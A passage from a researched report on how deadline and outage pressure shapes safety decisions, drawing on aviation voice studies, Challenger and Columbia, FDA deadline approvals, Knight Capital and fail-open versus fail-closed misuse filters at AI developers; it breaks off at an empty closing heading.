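Most flight attendants feared punishment, while pilots worried more about damaging their relationship with the other pilot. Pursers, who link the cabin with the cockpit, were the most likely to mention time pressure and a conflict between safety and efficiency. A team lead at an AI developer is in a similar position when deciding whether to take an engineer's worry to the executives just before a launch. The pursers' answers are some of the most direct evidence that urgency itself keeps people quiet, but they come from people at one airline recalling their own motives.

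Cockpit recordings preserve what crews said, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Research assistants marked every remark in which a flight crew member raised a hazard. They then judged from the next three turns of conversation whether the others had acted on the remark, agreed with it, disagreed with it or ignored it.

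Crews raised at least one hazard in all but two of the accidents, so few of the accidents can be blamed on nobody speaking up. In 82 accidents the crew responded well to every concern. In 33 they responded poorly at least twice, and in one of those accidents they did so 33 times. Crews listened less to junior members than to captains. On average, though, the responses were favourable, so poor listening was a serious problem on only a minority of flights. Even a good response did not always prevent an accident. On SAS 751 the first officer repeatedly reported engine trouble and the crew recognised the problem, but the engines had taken in ice and nobody could fix them.

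The survey and the recordings can both be right because they count different things. A crew could stay silent about half of its concerns and still voice at least one on nearly every flight. The study of the recordings also set a low bar for speaking up. It counted a remark by the first officer of United Airlines 173, who said "We can't make anything" when the engines were already failing for lack of fuel. Recordings also can't capture concerns that nobody mentioned. Noort and colleagues had no recordings from safe flights or near misses, in which a timely warning may have saved the aircraft.

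Some of the poor listening resembles the narrowed attention that threat-rigidity theory predicts. On Kalitta 808, the flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was flying too slowly, but the rest of the crew were busy looking for a strobe light to guide their landing. The aircraft stalled and crashed. On TWA 514, the first officer complained that the altimeter reading was jumping around while the captain was concentrating on spotting the ground. The complaint was easy to miss because it sounded more like irritation than alarm. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) study such half-expressed concerns as "muted" safety voice in *The sounds of safety silence*.

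On flights with poor listening, people also spoke up less about safety. Noort and colleagues infer that people give up after a rebuff, which would fit the Nokia interviews. But the analysis compared whole flights, so it cannot establish whether the poor listening came first, and listening accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how much people spoke up.

Silence and poor listening can also occur separately. Junior crew members spoke up less at airlines from countries where people more readily accept unequal power. Noort and colleagues found no sign that captains at those airlines listened less well, though they had expected it.

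### Telling silence from poor listening

After an accident, silence and poor listening look much the same from outside, because in both cases someone in the organisation knew about the danger and the decision still went ahead, but the remedies differ. When staff are silent, managers have to ask for concerns directly, make raising them less risky, and bypass the people who soften them. When staff speak and nobody responds, the company has to require someone to respond or give the decision to somebody else. It may also have to address its leaders' fear. Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making*, credit Nokia's later move from phones to network equipment partly to an approach that spread the work of managing its leaders' emotions among several people.

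A campaign that encourages employees to speak up addresses only their silence. If executives already ignore warnings, the campaign could do harm, because more employees will learn from experience that speaking up is futile.

An auditor or embedded assessor could look for several signs:

- If people raised a concern and nobody listened, it should appear in messages, tickets or minutes from before the decision. If they stayed silent, it will probably surface only in private chats between colleagues or in confidential interviews afterwards.
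- Successive drafts of a report can show where a warning disappeared. If the engineer's draft contains it and the executives' summary does not, the managers in between kept silent, and encouraging engineers to speak will not help.
- An executive who is surprised by the concern may never have received it, whereas one who can immediately explain why it did not matter probably did. Surprise is easy to fake, so the auditor should also check who opened the document.
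- Progress reports that stay favourable until several projects slip at once suggest silence, as at Nokia. Reports that list the same unresolved problem month after month suggest poor listening.
- People who stayed silent can usually describe what they thought would happen to them, or why they thought it pointless to speak. People who went unheard can name whom they told, when, and what the reply was.
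- If someone raises a concern several times, gets no answer and then stops, poor listening has probably produced the silence, and the company should repair the listening first.

The number of concerns people raise is, by itself, a poor guide to whether they are being heard. In the cockpit recordings, crews spoke up less but listened better after airlines began training them in teamwork around 1981. Noort and colleagues suggest that crew members had less need to repeat themselves when others listened the first time. If nobody uses a developer's safety channel, managers may be fixing problems promptly, or staff may have given up.

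An executive can also listen carefully to a concern and reject it. Noort and colleagues scored disagreement as worse than ignoring a remark, although a captain may sometimes have had good reason to disagree. In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) propose judging listeners by whether they engage with the concern, which is a fairer test. At an AI developer, that could mean asking for the data, running another test or writing down a reason for going ahead. According to LSE, the same researchers developed a tool for rating such responses in real conversations. They built it for aviation, but other industries could adapt it.

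Collecting this evidence can make people less candid. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) warn that this can happen when lasting records of failure identify individuals. An engineer who knows that an auditor will read every draft may leave a safety warning out of the first one.

### Researchers who could work elsewhere

Many AI researchers could easily find another job, which should make them less afraid to speak up than a flight attendant. The Nokia study supports this. Most of its middle managers lived in Finland and could see no better employer, and Vuori and Huy think this made them more afraid of their superiors. The few managers who had money and a reputation of their own spoke more plainly.

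But another job offer does not replace everything a person could lose. Vuori and Huy compare a junior engineer who joins Google with a Nobel Prize winner who does the same. The engineer gains much more status from the company, so probably has more to fear there. Few companies train frontier models, and a researcher who leaves one may lose access to its most capable systems, as well as close colleagues and work that seemed important.

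In The Irish Times' *Perils of speaking up at work too often deter staff from voicing* (2024), the researcher Megan Reitz says that employees often fear raising concerns even in organisations with supposedly flat hierarchies. Friendly bosses may not realise that their staff do not find them approachable. Staff at an informal AI developer may therefore keep more concerns to themselves than its leaders think.

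Being able to leave does even less to convince people that speaking up will change anything. Nokia's most secure critics spoke up, and the executives dismissed their views. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* (2014) describes research by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan that identified a feeling of powerlessness as one of the root causes of silence. A researcher with three job offers may still have no power over next week's release. She may also find it easier to resign than to keep arguing, and then the company loses the person most likely to repeat the warning.

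The dangers also differ in how soon they cause harm and to whom. Vuori and Huy suggest that people on a flight deck have a strong reason to be honest because a misunderstanding there has immediate consequences, whereas a lie in a business can go undetected for months. The airline survey weakens this argument, since crews who shared the danger with their passengers still stayed silent half the time. AI researchers have less of this incentive to be honest, because if they keep quiet about a worrying test result, nothing may go wrong for months, and the harm may then fall on strangers. The researchers' evidence is also often less clear than a low airspeed reading, so it is harder for them to satisfy the unspoken rule about having solid data.

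None of these studies measured silence among staff at an AI developer. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that cultures of "no bad news" and relentless rush are widespread in information technology, and that AI developers should learn from disasters in other industries. They base this on past accidents and general observation, not on a survey of AI staff.

The research suggests that some people at a developer will stay silent about a danger while others at the same developer will speak up and be ignored. Well-known researchers can speak up with little risk to their standing, so their main problem is likely to be that nobody acts on what they say. Junior staff depend more on the company for their standing, and team leads have to report other people's bad news to their superiors, so both are more likely to keep quiet. An auditor who interviews only the well-known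 researchers could correctly find that concerns are ignored but miss that junior staff and team leads aren't raising theirs.

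## How a deadline changes the standard of proof

Managers who listen to an engineer's concerns still have to decide how much evidence they need and who must supply it. As a deadline approaches, the burden of proof can shift from those who want to go ahead to those who want to wait, without anyone proposing the change. The best-documented case is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger.

### The evening before Challenger

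The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) took testimony from the people who had argued about the launch the night before. It traced the accident to a joint in the right booster rocket whose seals failed to hold back hot gas.

Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned on the afternoon of 27 January that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. No shuttle had flown with its O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints, colder than 53°F (12°C). On the 53°F flight, a year earlier, gas had blown past the first O-ring in both boosters and left jet-black grease behind it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, thought cold rubber would be too stiff to close the gap in time.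 He compared using cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

The engineers' evidence had two weaknesses. Gas had also passed an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. Boisjoly also could not quantify the danger when NASA asked him to. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying to get data on the rubber's resilience since October.

At about 8:45 pm, Thiokol's engineers in Utah presented their charts by telephone to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster programmes, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so Thiokol could have stopped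 the launch by repeating its recommendation.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the joint would still have one effective seal. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol's staff took about 30. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision without the engineers, and Kilminster rejoined the call to recommend launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

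Lund later explained why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready to fly, he said, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and his colleagues tried to prove that the motor would fail and could not. He did not notice this reversal until several days later.

The engineers were trying to meet a standard of proof that nobody could have met. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had held in the cold. A proof that all the seals would fail would therefore have been wrong, even though the launch was a disaster.

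The next morning, much the same thing happened to a second contractor, Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself. Rockwell worried that ice on the launch tower might damage the vehicle. John Peller, a Rockwell vice president, told NASA that he could not prove the launch was safe, as NASA normally asked him to do. The Commission wrote that NASA appeared to be requiring Rockwell to prove that the launch was unsafe. It also found that Rockwell had been ambiguous, and that ice did not cause the accident. But different NASA managers ran that meeting, so the change in the burden of proof probably did not depend only on how persuasive Mulloy and Hardy were.

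### Did pressure distort the decision?

Lund's reversal comes unusually close to meeting the test for distortion, because he gave opposite answers within about three hours. But the launch was just as near when he gave his first answer, so the deadline alone can't explain the second. He had since heard his customer's reaction, and the Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. The evidence had also changed a little. Mason testified that the private discussion had brought up tests in which O-rings still sealed after engineers cut large pieces out of them.

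Several of those involved thought nothing unusual had happened. Mason and Lund remembered the managers' final discussion as rational and unemotional, and Hardy thought the call was much like other debates about readiness to fly.

Mulloy's defence is better than popular accounts of the launch suggest. NASA had no rule about the temperature of the joint, and it had flown 24 times under its existing rules. In his view, Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, one that might have kept the shuttle grounded until April. It is reasonable to expect people who want a new rule to justify it. But the existing rules had never been tested in such cold, so 24 successes under them were weak evidence about the 25th launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, said he could understand why NASA disputed the proposed 53°F limit. But he believed that the motor was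 qualified only down to 40°F, and he could not see how NASA could accept a recommendation to launch below that. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant. If McDonald was right, NASA would have had to wait for a warmer day even if it rejected the engineers' new rule.

### The same test result, two decisions

A simple calculation shows how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose an AI developer tests a new model for a serious fault, such as a way for attackers to get past its misuse filter. The test is inconclusive, and everybody agrees there is still a 30% chance that the fault exists.

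Suppose staff at a company estimate a 70% chance that a model is free of a particular fault. If those who want to release the model must be at least 95% sure that the fault is absent, the company holds it back. If those who want to wait must be at least 95% sure that the fault is present, the company releases it. The two rules agree when the estimated chance of the fault is at most 5% or at least 95%, but they give opposite answers for any estimate in between.

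| Chance of a serious fault | Supporters of release must show it is safe | Doubters must show it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Release | Release |
| 30% | Hold | Release |
| 97% | Hold | Hold |

Which rule is better depends on the cost of waiting and the cost of releasing a faulty model. Suppose waiting a month costs $20 million and gives staff time to find and repair any fault, while releasing a faulty model causes $400 million of harm, including harm to people outside the company. If the chance of a fault is 30%, an immediate release costs $120 million on average, six times as much as waiting. The two options break even when the chance of a fault equals the cost of waiting divided by the cost of the harm. Here that is 20/400, or 5%, which is the risk the first rule allows.

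Suppose a rival releases a better model, and the cost of waiting triples to $60 million. The break-even point rises to 15%. The company can accept more risk than before without distorting its decision, but it should still hold back a model with a 30% chance of a serious fault. Reversing the burden of proof, so that doubters must be 95% sure of a fault, would make sense only if a month's delay cost $380 million, which is nearly as much as the accident and 19 times the original cost of waiting.

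Real executives seldom have such neat figures and rarely announce a threshold. Near a deadline, they are more likely to ask "What is actually wrong with it?" than "How do we know it works?", which they would have asked a month earlier.

If supporters of a release must show that the model is safe, skipping tests weakens their case, but if doubters must show that it is dangerous, skipping tests makes a release easier. A deadline that both shortens testing and shifts the burden of proof to the doubters therefore does more damage than either change would alone.

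### Pictures that nobody took of Columbia

NASA's second shuttle disaster shows what can happen to the search for evidence. A piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch on 16 January 2003. According to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*, engineers reviewing launch film noticed the strike the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done.

*Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reports that the head of the mission management team never learned of three requests for spy satellite images of the shuttle Columbia in orbit. NASA officially withdrew one informal request, and a senior official at its headquarters turned down an offer of help from an Air Force agency. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. Furniss, writing for FlightGlobal, reports that Hal Gehman,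 who chaired the investigation, told Congress that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome.

If managers want proof of damage before they will ask for a picture, engineers who suspect damage can never provide it, because they need the picture to prove it. An AI developer would create the same problem by refusing to spend a week on a deeper test until somebody showed that the model had failed such a test. At NASA, though, muddled communication also played a large part, because requests for a picture never reached the head of the mission team.

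The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) also found that, in the years before the flight, managers had come to accept foam loss as a matter of repairs between flights rather than of safety, even though the shuttle's design requirements did not allow foam to come loose. They were under intense pressure to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by an artificial deadline.

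This history makes Columbia a poor example of an acute crisis. The engineers had about two weeks and good reason to hurry, but managers who saw foam as a maintenance problem had no reason to feel they were in an emergency.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

Researchers have studied large numbers of ordinary decisions to find out how often deadlines lead to worse ones, which two famous accidents can't establish. These include decisions by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Under agreements with the drug industry dating from 1992, companies pay the agency fees and it aims to decide on applications by set dates. No law requires it to meet them, but according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Congress considers how well the agency has met them when renewing its authority to collect the fees,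 which in 2008 paid for about half of the agency's spending on new drug reviews.

In a 2008 article for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with all the other drugs it approved. They counted a safety problem as severe if the drug left the market or had to carry the agency's strongest warning. They first reported severe problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the rest. After the FDA pointed out mistakes, Carpenter published revised figures of 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

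The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to three. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

The FDA rejected the finding. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not reproduce the original numbers, and that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. But in the corrected count, only 28% of approvals fell in the final two months, so the two sides may have been measuring from different dates. According to CTV News, the agency's figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's head of drugs, said the agency would not approve a drug if it was not ready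 to.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) revisited the question with more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Approvals clustered just before deadlines, and those drugs later had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Data from the agency's advisory committees suggested that the problems might arise at the end of a review, when staff should be deciding what the label will say and how to manage the drug's risks.

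Carpenter and colleagues also explain why an agency might hurry even if it cares about safety. Everybody can see when it misses a deadline, and the punishment is quick and easy to measure. The harm from a poor approval is uncertain, hard to measure and possibly years away. Executives at an AI developer face a similar imbalance when they will lose customers this month if they launch late, while a faulty model might hurt somebody next year.

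In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the later study using what they considered cleaner data and more plausible controls, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in that answer, but the criticism seems reasonable because a drug with puzzling trial results may both take longer to review and be more likely to cause trouble later, whatever the deadline.

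The drug studies are therefore only suggestive. Even if the link is real, it could arise because reviewers had less time, without any change in who had the burden of proof.

### Injuries near an earnings target

Companies also face deadlines that investors set. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) found that American companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts had higher rates of workplace injury and illness than companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. The first group also tended to increase employees' workloads and cut discretionary spending.

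If financial trouble alone caused injuries, companies that missed their targets should have had high injury rates too. The pattern fits better with managers cutting back on safety when that could still help them reach a target, much as prospect theory would predict. The study can't show what any manager was thinking, and workplace injuries are very different from decisions to release a model. But the results suggest that a developer close to its revenue target may need more watching than one that has already missed it.

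### Years of pressure or one bad evening

Review dates and earnings forecasts are scheduled, so they are not acute crises. The studies might therefore support a different explanation of bad safety decisions, that chronic pressure lowers the standard of proof and a crisis only reveals how far it has already fallen.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that before the Challenger disaster, NASA and Thiokol repeatedly saw the shuttle's O-rings behave in ways the design did not allow, found reasons to accept each instance, and gradually came to regard the damage as normal. She called this the "normalization of deviance". Kroll and colleagues, who apply her work to AI, stress that this normalization grew out of social, political and economic conditions and was not confined to the O-rings.

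The Commission's evidence gives her considerable support. NASA had known since 1982 that the failure of a booster joint could destroy a shuttle. In July 1985, after finding damage to a backup O-ring, it imposed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six consecutive flights before Challenger, and the managers above him who approved the launch did not know the constraint existed. His office did not log O-ring erosion as an anomaly. Boisjoly himself had accepted the risk in warmer weather. His first chart on the night was unchanged from an earlier presentation and included the reasons for continuing to fly.

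David Robinson makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, where he led transparency work on the safety team until he resigned in October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his essay for *The Atlantic*, which says OpenAI takes too little care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He thinks trial and error served the company well but has become too dangerous as models grow more capable, and he wants the slow planning and layers of backup that nuclear plants use. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, adds that Robinson led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases. By his account, staff were so busy sprinting that they seldom got to consider major changes.

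Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, had made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the preceding years (Fortune, 2024). Two such complaints more than two years apart are hard to attribute to one bad week. But people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, and Leike had been at odds with the leadership for some time.

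OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. These measures could reduce the harm from a mistake, but they do not address the criticism that people have too little time to think.

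OpenAI had already defended learning by experience in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. Limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, designed new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use. It concluded that the episode supported deploying models in stages and learning from each one. Robinson could accept this and still object, because the approach works only while the failures are small enough to recover from. In the same week that he resigned, though, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, so in that case, at least, the burden of proof stayed with the people who wanted to launch.

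### How to tell them apart

The chronic and acute accounts both predict poor decisions during a crisis, but they differ on what happens in a quiet month. If acute pressure is to blame, a developer would require less proof of safety after a shock and return to its usual standard once the shock had passed, whereas if the problem is chronic, the standard would be about as low in the quiet month.

An embedded assessor could check whether deadlines change the standard of proof by listing every inconclusive safety result from the past two years and noting whether the developer ran another test or went ahead. Suppose it ran another test 60% of the time in ordinary weeks, but only 20% of the time in the two weeks after a rival's release. Acute pressure would be the likely cause, unless the harm from waiting had really increased enough to justify the difference. If the figure was 20% throughout, the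 release would explain very little. Meeting minutes would also help, because they may record who had to justify their position.

The dates of waivers and other exceptions to the safety rules can also help distinguish chronic from acute pressure. Chronic pressure should produce exceptions at a slow, steady rate, whereas acute pressure should produce them mostly around crises, and they should expire soon afterwards. Exceptions might also cluster around crises but stay in force, as people get used to working without the safeguard. Both accounts would then be partly right, because each crisis would lower the standard a little further.

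Both also seem to be partly right about Challenger. The pressure of one evening can hardly explain six consecutive waivers. But Lund, who had worked with NASA for years, testified that he had never before had to prove that his company was not ready. If he remembered correctly, the argument on 27 January shifted the burden of proof at Thiokol, which years of accepting damaged O-rings had not done. The long neglect still mattered that night, because Boisjoly had been asking for data for three months and did not have it when NASA demanded numbers.

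The test will be hardest to apply at the kind of company that Robinson describes, because if staff sprint all year, there is no calm month to compare with the crisis. An assessor would have to compare teams that had a launch date with teams that did not, or decisions made before and after a pause. If the standard were low everywhere, special rules for emergencies would do little good, and the developer would need to launch less often or allow more time for testing.

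## Deciding during an outage

During an outage, engineers may have only minutes to choose between keeping a service down and restoring it without one of its safeguards.

No public case shows an AI developer dropping a misuse filter to restore service, so claims about how pressure would distort that choice are predictions, based on the research on threat and silence and on failures at other companies. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that it never happens, because outage reports can be very short. Anthropic explained an outage that lasted from 26 to 27 March 2026 in three sentences, blaming a network fault and describing moving work to healthy machines, without mentioning safeguards (reproduced by the outage tracker Pingoru, 2026).

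The closest case is OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that a maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider had disrupted ChatGPT and other services. As the services recovered, the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic switched on and blocked legitimate traffic too. To restore service, OpenAI's engineers arranged for the provider to lift the defences around critical infrastructure. These defences protected the network and did not restrict what users could ask a model. OpenAI did not say when they came back on.

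### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A much better-documented emergency happened in finance, at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software traded out of control for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

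Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and orders meant for the new code switched it on. A change that Knight made in 2005 and never tested had disabled the check that stopped the old code once an order was filled, so it kept trading.

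From 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails with an error message that named the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool lagged during heavy trading and did not display the account's $2 million limit.

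Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then also started running the old code, which made the problem worse. By the time Knight stopped the system, it had turned 212 customer orders into four million trades.

Engineers usually try undoing the latest change first, and it usually works. When a routing change overloaded ChatGPT's servers on 14 July 2026, OpenAI reversed it, and service recovered about 40 minutes after the trouble began (OpenAI, 2026). Knight's engineers also undid their latest change, but it was the only thing keeping seven servers working properly. Their choice of the usual repair fits threat-rigidity theory, but the SEC's order does not describe what they thought or discussed, and calm engineers with the same poor information might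 have done the same.

The SEC mostly criticised Knight's lack of preparation. Knight had no procedures for responding to incidents, and its technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### Declaring an incident

Declaring an incident alerts everyone in the company to an emergency, calls in the people who can help, and starts a record of what they do. Delay gives the fault time to spread, but declaring early wakes people who may not be needed, and after too many false alarms they learn to ignore the next one.

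Pressure is likely to cause delay. An engineer who suspects that her own change broke the service has a reason to try fixing it quietly first, and the research on silence suggests that many people would. Automatic alerts remove that choice. Cloudflare (2025), which carries and protects web traffic, reported that during its outage on 5 December 2025, automated alerts led it to declare an incident three minutes after the fault began.

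Most outage alerts detect whether a service is answering. If a misuse filter breaks and the model keeps answering, the graphs look healthy and no customer complains. Developers therefore need a rule that the loss of a safeguard is an incident in itself, and so do companies that depend on another company's filter. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) reports about 36 hours of elevated errors in a service that other companies use to check content for harmful material. Each of those companies needed to decide whether to keep its product running without the check, and some may not have realised this.

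### Putting one person in command

Fire services in California developed the incident command system in the 1970s, after wildfires in which separate agencies had struggled to work together. One incident commander, who need not be the most senior person present, has overall responsibility. Everyone else reports to exactly one supervisor, and command passes only by an explicit handover. The commander appoints a safety officer, who watches for hazards and can halt an unsafe act without asking the commander first.

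Software companies commonly put one person in command during an outage, because two engineers making separate repairs can easily undo each other's work. But the response then depends heavily on that person's attention, which tends to narrow under threat. If nobody has named a commander, people under stress will probably defer to the most senior person on the call. A chief executive who joins only to ask how long the repair will take could end up in command without intending to.

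The safety officer is less common in software companies' versions of the system. At an AI developer, this person would know what each safeguard does and could stop a colleague from removing one. The job would be harder than at a fire, where the safety officer mainly protects colleagues from dangers they can all see, such as a weak roof. An AI developer's safety officer would be protecting strangers from harm that might never happen, while customers complained about the outage. An overly cautious officer could also do harm by needlessly delaying the return of service to a hospital.

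### Restoring service with or without the filter

When a safeguard breaks, a system fails open if the service continues and fails closed if it stops. Engineers can build in either behaviour beforehand or choose between them during an outage.

Google's Gemini models in effect failed closed on 27 February 2026, returning errors instead of unfiltered responses for about two hours. Google Cloud attributed the errors to a recent configuration change in an early notice, *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026). Google explained in a fuller report, reproduced by Pingoru (2026), that the change had disrupted the safety filtering service for all Gemini models. Engineers resolved the problem by reversing the change and adding capacity. Google did not say whether anyone had suggested running Gemini without the filter.

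Microsoft chose to let the content filter fail open for most of the models it sells through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without it. The reply carries the usual success code, so customers have to look for an error message inside the reply to learn that the filter did not run.

There are good reasons to fail open. Nearly all requests are harmless, some are urgent, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will still refuse many of them without the filter. But an attacker who can overload the filter gets access to an unfiltered model. A missing filter can also go unnoticed for a long time, whereas people repair a stopped service quickly.

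Developers can sometimes avoid the choice. Cloudflare now prefers to "fail stale", going back to the last configuration that worked. This would work for a filter broken by a bad update, as Google's was, but not for one whose servers have lost power.

Infrastructure engineers have good reasons to make a habit of failing open. In its report on a June 2025 outage, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google promised that its quota checks, which limit how much each customer can use, would fail open. Cloudflare calls failing open "a much better outcome than downtime" for its bot detection system. If a quota check is missing for an hour, some customers use more than they should. Engineers who have learned from such cases may, under pressure, treat a misuse filter the same way, although the harm from a missing filter could be far greater.

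This example uses invented numbers to compare the options. Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour, and one in 10,000 would get a seriously harmful answer without a filter. The filter catches 95% of these answers, but it breaks and will take three hours to repair. Identified business customers send 40% of all requests, and only one in 200,000 of theirs would get such an answer without the filter.

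| Over three hours | Requests served | Harmful answers | Requests per harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service, with the filter | 3 million | 15 | 200,000 |
| Everyone, without the filter | 3 million | 300 | 10,000 |
| Identified businesses only, without the filter | 1.2 million | 6 | 200,000 |
| Staying down | 0 | 0 | – |

Restoring the service to everyone produces 20 times the usual number of harmful answers. If the company restores it only to identified businesses, harmful answers occur at the same rate it accepts on a normal day, so there is little reason to keep those customers waiting.

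Whether to go further depends on how much harm a harmful answer does. Suppose an ordinary request is worth 10 cents to the person who makes it. Serving the businesses is worth $120,000 and leads to six harmful answers, so it makes sense if the average harm is below $20,000. Serving everyone else adds $180,000 in value and 294 harmful answers, so it makes sense only if the average harm is below about $610.

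If the average harm is above $20,000, the company should not be running the service even with the filter, since normal service has the same break-even point. In this example, staying down makes sense mainly if the company doubts its figure for business customers. Attackers using stolen business accounts could raise the number of harmful answers from six to 60, which would lower the break-even point for serving those customers to $2,000. For a filter that guards against biological weapons, such averages are of little use, because almost all of the expected harm could come from one very unlikely answer.

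Pressure would probably push responders to restore the service to everyone. Refused requests appear on a graph and customers complain about them, but nobody is counting the harmful answers, because the filter that would detect them is off. Responders who consider fewer options may also see only a choice between serving everyone and serving no one. Serving only identified businesses requires a way to separate them from other users, which engineers can hardly build during an outage. A company that was just in the newspapers for a harmful answer might instead keep every customer waiting, including those it could safely serve.

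### Approving emergency changes

Engineers normally have a colleague review a change and then try it on a few servers before the rest. In an emergency, they may skip both steps to save time. This could make the outage worse or remove more protection than they meant to.

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began while its engineers were protecting customers from a critical flaw in widely used web software. The main change looked risky, and they introduced it gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned the tool off. That step looked trivial, and they took much less care over it, using a system that reaches every server within seconds. They followed a standard procedure, but nobody had used that off switch on this type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had gone undetected for years. For 25 minutes, the bug affected websites accounting for about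 28% of Cloudflare's traffic.

An off switch for a misuse filter could cause similar trouble if engineers first use it during an outage. Google's engineers were better prepared in June 2025, when a new quota check began crashing worldwide. They had built a "red button" to turn off that check. They identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished turning the check off within 40, although the largest regions took longer to recover.

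OpenAI also made an emergency change to a usage limit. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 2 June 2026, part of the system that enforces these limits failed, and Codex, its coding tool, began rejecting legitimate requests. OpenAI made a temporary change that stopped the rejections while the system recovered, but did not explain whether any limit still applied in the meantime. That matters somewhat for safety, because usage limits slow down anyone trying to misuse a model on a large scale.

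A second person can check a change in a few minutes, and the SEC thought a simple double-check of Knight's installation could have prevented the disaster. If the service is down, responders can wait for that check, because the delay costs money and inconveniences customers but the model is not harming anyone. If a system is running and doing damage, they should disconnect it first and check the repair afterwards. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a five-minute review would have cost about $50 million while the system was still trading, but little once it had stopped.

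Developers also have to decide who may make emergency changes. Cloudflare found that too few people had emergency access and that they had too few tools. It has since created backup access to 18 key services. At an AI developer, broad access would speed up repairs but let more people remove a filter on their own. The developer could let many engineers repair the service but require two people, one from the safety team, to remove a safeguard.

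### Confirming that the safeguards are back

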